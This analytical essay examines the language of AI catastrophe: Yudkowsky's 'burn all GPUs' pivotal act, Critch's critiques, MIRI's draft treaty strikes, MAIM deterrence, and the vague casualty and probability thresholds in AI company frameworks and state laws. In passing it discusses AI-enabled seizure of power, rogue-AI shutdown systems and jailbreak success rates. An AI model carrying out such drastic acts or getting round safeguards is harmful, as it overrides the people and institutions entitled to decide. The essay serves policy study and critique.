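He chose something so drastic because he thinks nothing mild would work. People have looked for a "pivotal weak act", which an AI could perform while it was still too weak to be dangerous. He argues that there is none, because an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else in the world from building an AGI could not be considered safe on the grounds that it was weak. He therefore uses the phrase to test proposals for making AI safe, by asking whether they would work on a system that could shut down every GPU on Earth. He finds that many clever proposals fail at once.

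He offers it as an example, not as his plan. He writes that sending microscopic machines to hunt down all the GPUs would be needlessly difficult, and that the example is "a mild overestimate" of the power required. Every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people will discuss as respectable. He likes this example because, if someone is outraged by it, he can truthfully answer that he doesn't advocate it. So even this blunt phrase stands in for other acts that he preferred not to spell out.

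"Burn all GPUs" means that the people who control the first powerful AI order it to enter every country and destroy chips owned by rival developers, universities, armies and people who play video games. The people giving the order would probably work for a private company, because companies are building the most powerful systems. The phrase does not imply that any court, parliament or treaty has authorized this, and the chips' owners have not agreed to it.

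The phrase also gives no idea of how many people would die. Some presumably would if hospitals or emergency services depended on the chips. A nuclear-armed state whose military computers all failed on the same morning might conclude that an enemy had started a war, and retaliate against the wrong country. These are guesses, which a listener has to make because the phrase refers only to hardware. Similarly, one of Cohn's analysts told her that the Air Force targets shoe factories rather than people.

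Arbital's definition alone would not lead a reader to suspect that a pivotal act might be an attack on most of the world's computing industry, but people who learned the term from the example might think it always is one.

### "I'll take it"

*AGI Ruin* also states frankly how much risk Yudkowsky would accept. He was tired of people who thought he demanded perfection, and wrote that he would "take" a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

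Taken literally, this condition allows a 49 percent chance that everyone dies and a 51 percent chance that a billion people do. With just over eight billion people alive, that averages about four and a half billion deaths. Yudkowsky does not expect anyone to end up near this limit, because he thinks developers who could avoid near-certain extinction could, with slightly more effort, bring the chance of deaths on this scale below 5 percent. He set the standard so low to show that current methods cannot meet even that.

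Cohn tried describing "collateral damage" as the murder of 10 million women, men and children, but doubted that this would change the strategists' conclusions. Yudkowsky names a hundred times as many deaths unprompted and still accepts the risk of them. His conclusion follows from his premise that everybody will otherwise die. If that premise is true, refusing to compare the two outcomes would save nobody. Kahn made the same kind of comparison in his table of postwar states.

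Still, the sentence's candor does not make it humane. Yudkowsky adds that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", a standard based on the survival of the species, by which a future with a few thousand people counts as a success just as one with eight billion does. He does prefer fewer deaths, but he calls a smaller chance of killing fewer people "a nice luxury". And "I'll take it" is what a person says when accepting an offer, though the billion people would be the ones to die.

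A colleague later turned the sentence into a working definition of "safe", while complaining that the word misleads people. An AGI was safe if deploying it carried no more than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Whether "the group" or "the world" allows it

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and co-author of *ARCHES*, had already criticized such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022). He describes people who want the first company with a safe AGI to "forcibly" shut down all the others, and lists ways it might do this. The company might hack its competitors and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots to find and wreck their hardware "without (directly) harming any humans". It might also flood the media with automated campaigns against them, or demonstrate some frightening power and tell them to close "or else". These examples supply much of the detail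 that the term "pivotal act" leaves out, although "(directly)" implies possible indirect harm that Critch doesn't describe.

Critch had heard the same argument for these plans from dozens of people. AGI could cause human extinction, and if the first group to build it makes a safe one but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts both premises, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". This change removes most of the support for the conclusion, because the original wording implies that the group already has the standing to permit or forbid what everyone else does. In Critch's version, the group is one party among many, and it can show governments what its systems can do and help them regulate the other projects.

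Critch also argues that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. Competitors who learn of the intention will fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will hurry and take more risks. The company will have to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as adversaries, and such people may come to distrust one another. If they get the power to carry out the act, they will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. He thinks humanity should have some means of destroying hardware in emergencies, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

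Some of the talk Critch objected to was joking. At gatherings of effective altruists and the LessWrong community, he had often heard that some AI company should "just melt all the chip fabs" (the factories that make chips) as soon as it had AGI. When he pressed the speakers, some replied that of course they didn't mean it, but at least a dozen people did mean such things. The jokes made it impossible to tell who was planning something, and he worried that outsiders would take all of the jokes seriously.

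One commenter answered that the supporters of pivotal acts had not committed a fallacy but had less hope than Critch of persuading institutions such as the United Nations, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another objected to the word "legitimate" in his phrase "legitimate global regulatory efforts". If someone had invented a COVID test in 2020, the commenter wrote, a critic could say that it didn't work, that it had side effects or that regulators had not approved it. Calling it "not legitimate" would blur these complaints together and make each seem to imply the others. Critch called this his favorite piece of feedback and rewrote the passage to refer to "consensual actors".

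### The immune system and the missile

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch offered an alternative he calls a "pivotal process". He argues that humanity may need a drastic change of course, but that many states and companies should each carry out part of it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI.

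In reply, Yudkowsky objected to the wording. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. "I said 'burn all GPUs' to be frank about these things being scary," he wrote. He recommended Orwell's "Politics and the English Language", which criticizes officials who used mild words to describe burning villages. I think Yudkowsky is right to prefer the violent phrase. "Immune system" suggests a body protecting itself, so readers are slower to ask who ordered the use of force.

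A commenter who works on hardware and software systems made the same point by changing one term. The commenter suspected that a non-nuclear "pulse emitter" would still need an explosive warhead, and suggested replacing the term with "ICBM", an intercontinental missile. In the commenter's view, this gives the proposal "a different tone" and makes one wonder how often the system would mistake an innocent computer for a rogue AI, and whether it would fire at one in China or Russia. The substitution is unfair to Critch, because people associate ICBMs with nuclear warheads, which he had ruled out, but both questions also apply to his emitters.

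Other replies concerned the word "safer". A plan can be safer because it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, or because it makes a disaster from any cause less likely. Critch and his opponents could therefore agree on every fact about a plan and still disagree about whether it was "safer". According to one commenter, when American regulators held back COVID tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the shortage of tests did far more harm. Spreading a plan across many institutions may likewise make the plan itself less likely to cause a disaster, but raise the overall risk if it is then too slow to stop a careless developer.

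Some commenters wanted to drop the term "pivotal act". One pointed out that the definition excludes gradual efforts, such as one that would probably get another 20 percent of AI developers to take safety seriously each year. A reader of *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* added that the term "nudges people to come up with heroic actions", although complex systems seldom become safer that way. This objection is close to Cohn's argument because it concerns which ideas occur to people who use the term, rather than how harsh or mild it sounds. The other side feared that if people came to regard pivotal acts as villainous, they would stop discussing them candidly, and humanity would be unprepared if it turned out to need one.

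### "Subject to mission requirements"

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, used to talk mainly about what a company might do with its own AGI. Since changing its strategy in 2024, it has campaigned for what its *Announcing* (2026) calls "a global halt" to frontier AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for such a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and monitors AI chips. Article XII would authorize any member state to take "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that someone was still trying to build a superintelligence.

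These include cyber operations, the seizure of chips and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". The drafters' notes mention airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. The treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. The "AI hardware" could therefore be in a building full of students, although members could attack it only to stop work toward superintelligence.

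This language is more bureaucratic than "burn all GPUs", but it is also more informative because it specifies who may act and on what authority. The attacking state must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and a council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. The draft rules out annexation and regime change. It lists precedents, including the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Scher and colleagues note that similar treaties often leave such threats implicit. They decided to be explicit because the deterrent works better if everyone understands it.

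The draft by Scher and colleagues uses mild language where people might get hurt. It would have members minimize "collateral harm", whether to civilians or to essential services, but only "wherever practical" and "subject to mission requirements". Unlike "burn all GPUs", the draft mentions civilians, but the second condition puts the mission ahead of them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says only that the article "obliges signatories to minimize collateral harm", omitting both qualifications. The *Summary* also describes the operations as "narrow" and "targeted", which recalls the strategists' "surgically clean strike". Here the adjectives state a condition that the attack must meet, but a reader could easily mistake them for a prediction that the attack will meet it.

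"Protective" describes a strike from the attackers' side. Under the draft, members agree that a strike which meets the conditions is "not construed as an act of aggression". Article XII also applies to states that never signed, so such a state could lose a data center and the people working in it, and under the treaty the strike would not count as aggression. Abecassis, one of the drafters, calls a "defensive military coalition" a key frame for understanding the agreement. The drafters justify this by citing the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but the coalition's defense could consist of striking first.

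### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Other writers have borrowed directly from the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They modeled their central term, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower dares launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, no state completes a superintelligence because its rivals would wreck the project first.

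The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" understates the violence involved, while its acronym, MAIM, may overstate it. A malfunction is usually nobody's fault, but here a foreign government causes it on purpose. To maim is to injure a person permanently, whereas the immediate target is a computer project. The comparison with MAD also makes the threat sound larger than it is, since the threat under MAD was the destruction of whole societies.

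*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that discusses the proposal, lists the means of maiming a project as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and "kinetic attacks". In physics, "kinetic" refers to motion, but in military usage a kinetic attack is one that uses physical force, such as a bomb or a missile, rather than computer code. Soldiers need to distinguish physical attacks from cyberattacks, which can also ruin a factory, but "bombing" would do this equally well in most sentences. A kinetic attack on a data center is an explosion in a building where technicians and guards work, but the term draws attention to the method of attack rather than to the people harmed.

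"Escalation" appears in the title of one of Kahn's books. The term refers to each side answering an attack with a worse one, possibly until they use nuclear weapons. Because it is a noun, a writer can warn that an attack risks escalation without saying which government would attack whose cities, or how. The word is still useful for reminding planners that a first strike may lead to others. Strategists once called missiles with several warheads "destabilizing". The word now describes AI projects that might upset the balance between states or escape human control, and it does not distinguish between these very different dangers.

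States in this race fear that a rival will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", often shortened to DSA. Bostrom defined this in *Superintelligence* as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. "Advantage" is a mild word for a position from which rivals could never recover, since it usually describes a lead that can still be lost. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner described one such advantage more plainly when he wrote that superintelligence would be able to overthrow the US government. The technical term is useful because it covers domination by a state, a company or an AI, but it also makes talk of "our" DSA sound much more acceptable than talk of ruling the world.

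### Describing and recommending

*Against racing to AGI* objects that MAIM could become "dangerously unstable". If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could deter one another only by threatening "ballistic attacks". The objection is to the strategy, but it also shows that the verb "maim" covers both corrupting a file and launching a missile barrage, although only the barrage is likely to kill staff.

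Hendrycks and his co-authors foresaw the complaint that they were calling for violence. In a list of questions in their paper, they ask whether they advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities, and answer that they do not. They say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist between major powers, just as people who analyzed MAD were not advocating nuclear war. They contrast MAIM, in which states hold back because they can already threaten one another's projects, with proposals for a "pivotal act" such as "melting all GPUs", which some private group might carry out by itself.

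A threat does differ from an attack, and a government from a company, but the answer goes beyond description. In the same passage, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang "suggest ways to build a stable deterrence regime", and a regime that someone has to build and maintain is a policy. Longterm Wiki's list of writing on the subject includes a later article by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja titled *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Recommending a threat in the sincere hope that nobody will carry it out, as the supporters of MAD did, is still a recommendation, and calling it a "dynamic" makes it sound like something nobody chose.

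The same list includes MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, about the changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. MIRI wants a treaty rather than a standoff, but it used the acronym to discuss the proposal. Cohn similarly had to say "preemptive strikes" before the strategists would talk to her at length.

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, dislikes this way of talking for nearly the opposite of Cohn's reason, because he finds it feverish rather than calm. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) compares it to prophecy about the end of the world. He argues that AI companies, defense contractors and military purchasing offices all gain from exaggerated threats, a process he calls "securitization". He also criticizes forecasts such as *AI 2027* for an "illusion of precision", because their exact-looking curves rest on doubtful assumptions.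 He adds that such fears are now widely shared among defense intellectuals.

Some of this depends on his opinion that the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 is about zero, which is hard to reconcile with the acceleration METR measured a year later. His remarks about incentives do not depend on that opinion, because a company can profit from describing a real danger.

Lindsay examines strategic language most closely when discussing a book that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and others before *Superintelligence Strategy*. He quotes its claims that AI will leave leaders unable to trust their most solid intelligence and that machines will kill people precisely and "with little degree of uncertainty". He considers these claims contradictory and concludes that anything follows from them. They are not quite contradictory, because a weapon can hit exactly what its operator aimed at while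 the operator is mistaken about who is there. But a reader who remembers only the claim about precision will expect fewer mistaken deaths than the claim about intelligence implies.

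## Acceptable risk: how many deaths the thresholds count

When Yudkowsky wrote that he would "take" a powerful AI with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, he named both a number of deaths and a probability. Companies that release AI models also accept some risk to other people's lives, but they rarely put it that way. They promise to keep risks at "acceptable levels" or to "sufficiently minimize" them, and they publish thresholds beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. Engineers have long used thresholds that combine a harm with a probability for nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works. Nearly all AI thresholds omit the probability, and some also omit the size of the harm.

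### One-tenth of one percent

In safety engineering, risk depends on how bad an event would be and how likely it is. An explosion that kills ten people once every thousand years has the same average toll as an accident that kills one person every hundred years. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody must act and below which they may carry on.

Engineers use this level to work out how reliable safety equipment must be. Suppose that a chemical tank would burst and kill its operator once every ten years if nothing stopped it, and that the regulator will tolerate such a death once in 50,000 years. A shutdown valve must then cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. Engineers rate this kind of reliability on a standard four-level scale, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West,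 2025) gives as an example of real risk thresholds. The valve would need to meet level 3, which covers equipment that fails between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times it is needed.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set comparable goals for whole power plants in June 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that the NRC's new policy statement outlined "acceptable levels of risk to the public", with the general aim that individuals bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". To quantify this aim, the NRC said that the average person near a plant should have a risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident of at most 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

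In the 1980s, accidents killed roughly one American in 2,000 each year, and cancer killed roughly one in 500. The goals therefore allow each neighbor a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million from an accident and 1 in 500,000 from cancer. If 10,000 people live nearby, these risks average out to one accident death every 200 years and one cancer death every 50 years.

"No significant additional risk" is as bland as anything in an AI company's policy, but people could dispute the numbers behind it. Many commenters from the nuclear industry had wanted 1 percent instead of 0.1. The policy statement influenced how the NRC later decided which improvements to require, though it was not a regulation. The goals count only deaths near the plant, so they leave out the loss of a town that nobody can live in for decades. They also limit the average individual's risk, so the same limits apply whether a plant's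 victims would die one at a time or all on one day.

### Thresholds on what a model can do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets its thresholds by capability, meaning what a model can do or help someone do, and does not say how probable severe harm may be. A model's biological capability is "High" if the model gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons. It is "Critical" if, for example, the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, which OpenAI says could cause millions of deaths. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

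This is a reasonable way to begin, because testers can find out whether a model gives correct advice about growing a virus, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate their frequency. Speed limits work the same way, since police measure a driver's speed and not the chance that the driver will kill someone. But the council that sets the limit can look up how many pedestrians die at 30 miles an hour and how many at 40. OpenAI requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Minimize" means to make as small as possible, but "sufficiently" allows for less than that. The phrase could describe a yearly risk of one in a hundred or one in a million. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

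The framework also leaves out harm that spreads slowly and can be undone, however many people it affects. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, including that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, and according to Fortune (2025) it now handles the use of its models in political campaigns through its terms of service and monitoring.

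OpenAI has a second definition with much lower numbers. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the risk of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how the company complies with Californian and European rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophe differently, and notes in the older one that its other safeguards cover smaller harms. Still, a reader who sees "severe harm" in an announcement about a new model has to know that it refers to the definition that starts at thousands.

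Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that such documents provide no quantitative threshold and do not define words such as "catastrophe".

Anthropic used to promise an acceptable level of risk and no longer does. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy, from 2023, matched each level of capability with safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company to "keep risks below acceptable levels", but gave no figure for those levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that it cannot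 promise acceptable risk on its own, because the overall danger also depends on other developers. It now aims to ensure that the benefits of its models outweigh their harms to the world.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it intends the term's "plain meaning" rather than a legal one. In ordinary usage, though, a catastrophe can be much smaller, such as the sinking of a crowded ferry. The policy is more concrete about new biological and chemical weapons, where the threshold concerns events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, so the comparison implies a very large death toll, which Anthropic does not state.

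Anthropic is exact elsewhere in the same policy. It explains that doubling the rate of AI progress could mean an 81-fold increase in a year instead of a ninefold one, and it distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) also describes its new Risk Reports as quantifying the risk from all its deployed models. But the policy sets no maximum probability for those estimates, so a reader could learn how large a risk was without learning whether it was too large.

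### Fifty people or a billion dollars

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments left each company to decide which risks were intolerable, with advice from governments where appropriate, even though the word sounds firmer than "unacceptable".

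Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are to define tiers of risk and determine whether a model's "systemic" risks are acceptable. The code does not set a tolerable number of deaths or a probability. OpenAI follows the code's vocabulary closely. It estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and commits to keeping the risks within "acceptable levels", allowing for "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI does not publish the limits from which those margins are measured.

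American state legislators have been more willing to specify casualty figures. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several kinds of incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. The governor signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The figures in SB 53 mainly determine which dangers large developers must plan for and report on, and do not cap the risk.

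OpenAI's version of the Californian definition mentions "fatalities" but not serious injuries. An attack that blinded sixty people and killed nobody would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's. The omission may make no practical difference, because OpenAI doesn't say that its definition covers only events with that many deaths, and it has to obey the law in any case.

The definitions compare as follows.

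| Document | People | Money | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC safety goals, 1986 | The average person near a plant dies | Not stated | 0.1% of other accident or cancer risks |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
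| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not stated (COVID-19 as a yardstick for new weapons) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| California, SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
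| New York, RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Not stated |

OpenAI's larger definition may soon change. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework, and *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) described the rewrite as already in progress. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

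All the casualty figures in the AI documents are minimums. Kahn's table of postwar states distinguished two million deaths from 160 million, but a definition that starts at 50 deaths puts 51 and eight billion in the same category. A minimum is sensible for deciding which incidents a company must report, because the law should cover disasters well short of extinction. But it doesn't help decide how much less likely a larger disaster should be than a smaller one.

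### Uplift, residual risk and marginal risk

Much of the reasoning from a model's capabilities to a decision to release it relies on three terms. One is "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives someone compared with what they could do without it. The word ordinarily suggests raised spirits, but here it can refer to help with making nerve gas. Some such term is necessary, because a model that repeats a page from a library book adds little to the danger, and without a comparison the library would count as dangerous too. However, the term describes the attack from the attacker's position and measures what the attacker gains.

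Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic compares the model with a hypothetical world where the best AI models are those of 2023. With a fixed date, a company cannot release a series of slightly more dangerous models and find each time that the latest adds almost nothing to the one before.

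"Residual risk" is the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that terrorists release a pathogen that kills a million people. A new model without safeguards would raise this to 5 in 1,000, but its safeguards prevent three-quarters of the increase, so the chance is 2 in 1,000. The model's residual risk is the remaining increase of 1 in 1,000, which averages a thousand deaths a year. Like "collateral damage", the term makes deaths sound like a by-product, though it does make clear that some risk remains. Engineers have always accepted that some risk will remain. Khlaaf and Myers West cite a standard definition of safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", under which a system can kill people and still count as safe.

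"Marginal risk" is the danger one model adds to that from everything already available. Suppose a competitor has released a similar model without safeguards, raising the chance of the attack to 5 in 1,000. Releasing a second such model might raise it only to 5.1 in 1,000, because would-be attackers can already use the competitor's. The second company can truthfully say that its release adds just 0.1 in 1,000, or a hundred deaths a year on average. But the competitor can then say the same about its own model, since withdrawing it would achieve little while the other was available. If each company takes the other's model as given, neither counts most of the increase from 1 to 5 in 1,000 as part of its own marginal risk.

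Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's actual clause is more restrictive. The company may relax its safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions rule out simply copying a reckless competitor, but a company that stays slightly more protective than its competitor can still lower its safeguards each time the competitor does.

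Anthropic reasons similarly about pausing. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument may be correct, and restating it bluntly as "We will continue because other companies would otherwise kill more people" would not refute it. Its weak point is the assumption that a pause would not change what other developers do. This weakness matters most for the leading companies, because rivals and governments watch them.

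### Eight thousand deaths a year

Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Multiplying the two numbers gives an average of 8,000 deaths a year, but in any given year the system would kill either everyone or nobody.

People say "one in a million" of things they don't expect to happen, so it is easy to dismiss a one-in-a-million annual risk of human extinction before considering the deaths involved. Restating the risk as "eight thousand expected deaths a year" makes those deaths explicit and allows a comparison with other dangers. If a safeguard would halve the risk, it would save 4,000 lives a year on average, and a government can compare its cost with that of safer roads. But "expected" here refers to a statistical average, and nobody expects 8,000 deaths in any given year. The phrase also makes extinction sound like a moderately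 serious disease. After a disease kills 8,000 people, survivors can bury the dead, find a cure and have children, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do these things, even if the average number of deaths is the same.

The same risk can also sound larger or smaller depending on the time period used. Over a century, it is about 1 in 10,000, or an average of 800,000 deaths.

Someone could also correctly say that the system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing any given person this year. The NRC used this kind of figure, and by that measure the AI's risk to a person is only about twice the agency's goal for accidents at a nearby reactor. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, would have allowed much more. Khlaaf and Myers West quote his proposal that the upper limit for nuclear power be about one death per 10,000 people a year, the level of risk people accept in routine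 living. If an AI that could kill everyone ran exactly at that limit, deaths would average 800,000 a year, and the chance of extinction would be about 1 percent per century.

Starr was writing about power plants, which cannot kill everyone, so the nuclear numbers do not simply carry over to AI. An individual's risk is the same whether people die separately or together, but extinction is dangerous because everyone dies together. A threshold for extinction risk would need to specify the number killed in one event as well as the risk to each person.

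### Who decides

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that because governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, companies and organizations concerned with AI safety have set their own standards. These groups justify their standards by citing an arms race with China and existential risks that the two researchers consider speculative. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism", and they worry most about military AI, where armed forces might accept systems that would fail an ordinary safety review.

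Their main example is the "safety case", which they found helps to set the standard for acceptable safety in Google DeepMind's framework. In established practice, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Someone else has already decided what counts as acceptable, and the engineers have to show that the system meets that standard. If developers instead choose the standard while arguing that their system is safe, they can choose one that the system will meet.

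They think the word "safety" has been degraded too. AI researchers use it largely to mean alignment and concerns about what models might enable people to do, whereas engineers use it to mean preventing a working system from hurting anyone. They quote JD Vance, the US vice president, who said that the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He was apparently dismissing the same methods that engineers use to keep power plants reliable.

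Khlaaf and Myers West take their political argument from Starr. He believed that technical experts in a democracy should only estimate risk, and that a society where they also decide how much risk people must bear is autocratic. He also distinguished between counting harms to society as a whole and counting harms to each individual. On the individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. According to Starr, autocratic and military institutions rely too much on the society-wide scale, while democracies combine the two. Khlaaf and Myers West see the emphasis on national advantage in AI as a shift toward the society-wide scale that Starr associated with autocracies.

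Some of this is unfair to the people they criticize. MIRI, an AI safety organization, wants a global halt, not faster adoption by armies. The society-wide scale also has uses outside the military, since it is the scale on which extinction differs from a series of separate accidents. The critics' doubts about what AI can do also look less justified now. In 2025 they called claims about dangerous capabilities hard to verify. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 2026 an OpenAI model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack on the computer running it.

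They also make the nuclear precedent sound more democratic than it was. The NRC's members are appointed, although they did invite public comment before settling on 0.1 percent. Still, the NRC is a public body that chose its figure in public, and no comparable body has chosen a probability for AI. California's elected legislators have since chosen a number of casualties, but GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the state's law, SB 53, as well as for the RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

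Khlaaf and Myers West want governments to bring together legislators, judges and civil society to decide, among other things, how many deaths people are prepared to accept. Cohn objected to experts who discussed mass death calmly and in technical language, but Khlaaf and Myers West criticize AI experts for not being technical enough. They argue that vague talk of catastrophe lets these experts avoid saying how many people may die.

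### What a written threshold allows

Companies could reply that a vague threshold is better than none, because outsiders can hold them to it. Some evidence supports this. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI defined Critical ability in cybersecurity as, for instance, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It said it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, the model that had broken into the browser, was the first to reach this level.

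Because OpenAI had published the definition, it could hardly claim that it had meant something more extreme. The written threshold also made it possible to compare the company's conduct with its rule. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It is debatable whether this amounted to halting development, and whether the company's description of the new safeguards amounts to a standard. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but when Astra did, the update was still only planned.

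OpenAI's final judgment, that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", is much harder to check. One of the figures it gave in support is that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests using tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate is not a probability of severe harm. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other defenses, including monitoring and restricted access, so the real danger may be far smaller, but it published no estimate of the risk that remains with all its defenses in place.

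In 2024, the AI governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies state how much risk would be too much. A company might say, for example, that its model must not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Because nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably yet, the researchers advised companies to use these risk limits to choose capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on capabilities when deciding whether to release a model. A company would therefore have to explain what level of risk, such as a death rate, its capability thresholds were based on. The researchers added that regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

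Readers can check numbers for mistakes, even when the numbers are uncertain. In the passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote, Starr's lower target for nuclear power appears both as 10⁻⁸ deaths per person a year and as 0.1 deaths a year per million people. The first figure equals 0.01 per million, so one of the two is wrong by a factor of ten. If OpenAI's standard for "sufficiently" were wrong by the same factor, readers could not tell, because there is no figure to check.

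In 2025 Max Tegmark and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that companies calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that the race to build AGI ends with humans losing control of the Earth. Tegmark hoped that if several companies published similar figures, governments would find the will to agree on safety rules. The constant is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. Before the first test, physicists had considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to a 1959 account, Compton decided that the project should stop if the probability was more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, later insisted that the reaction was impossible.

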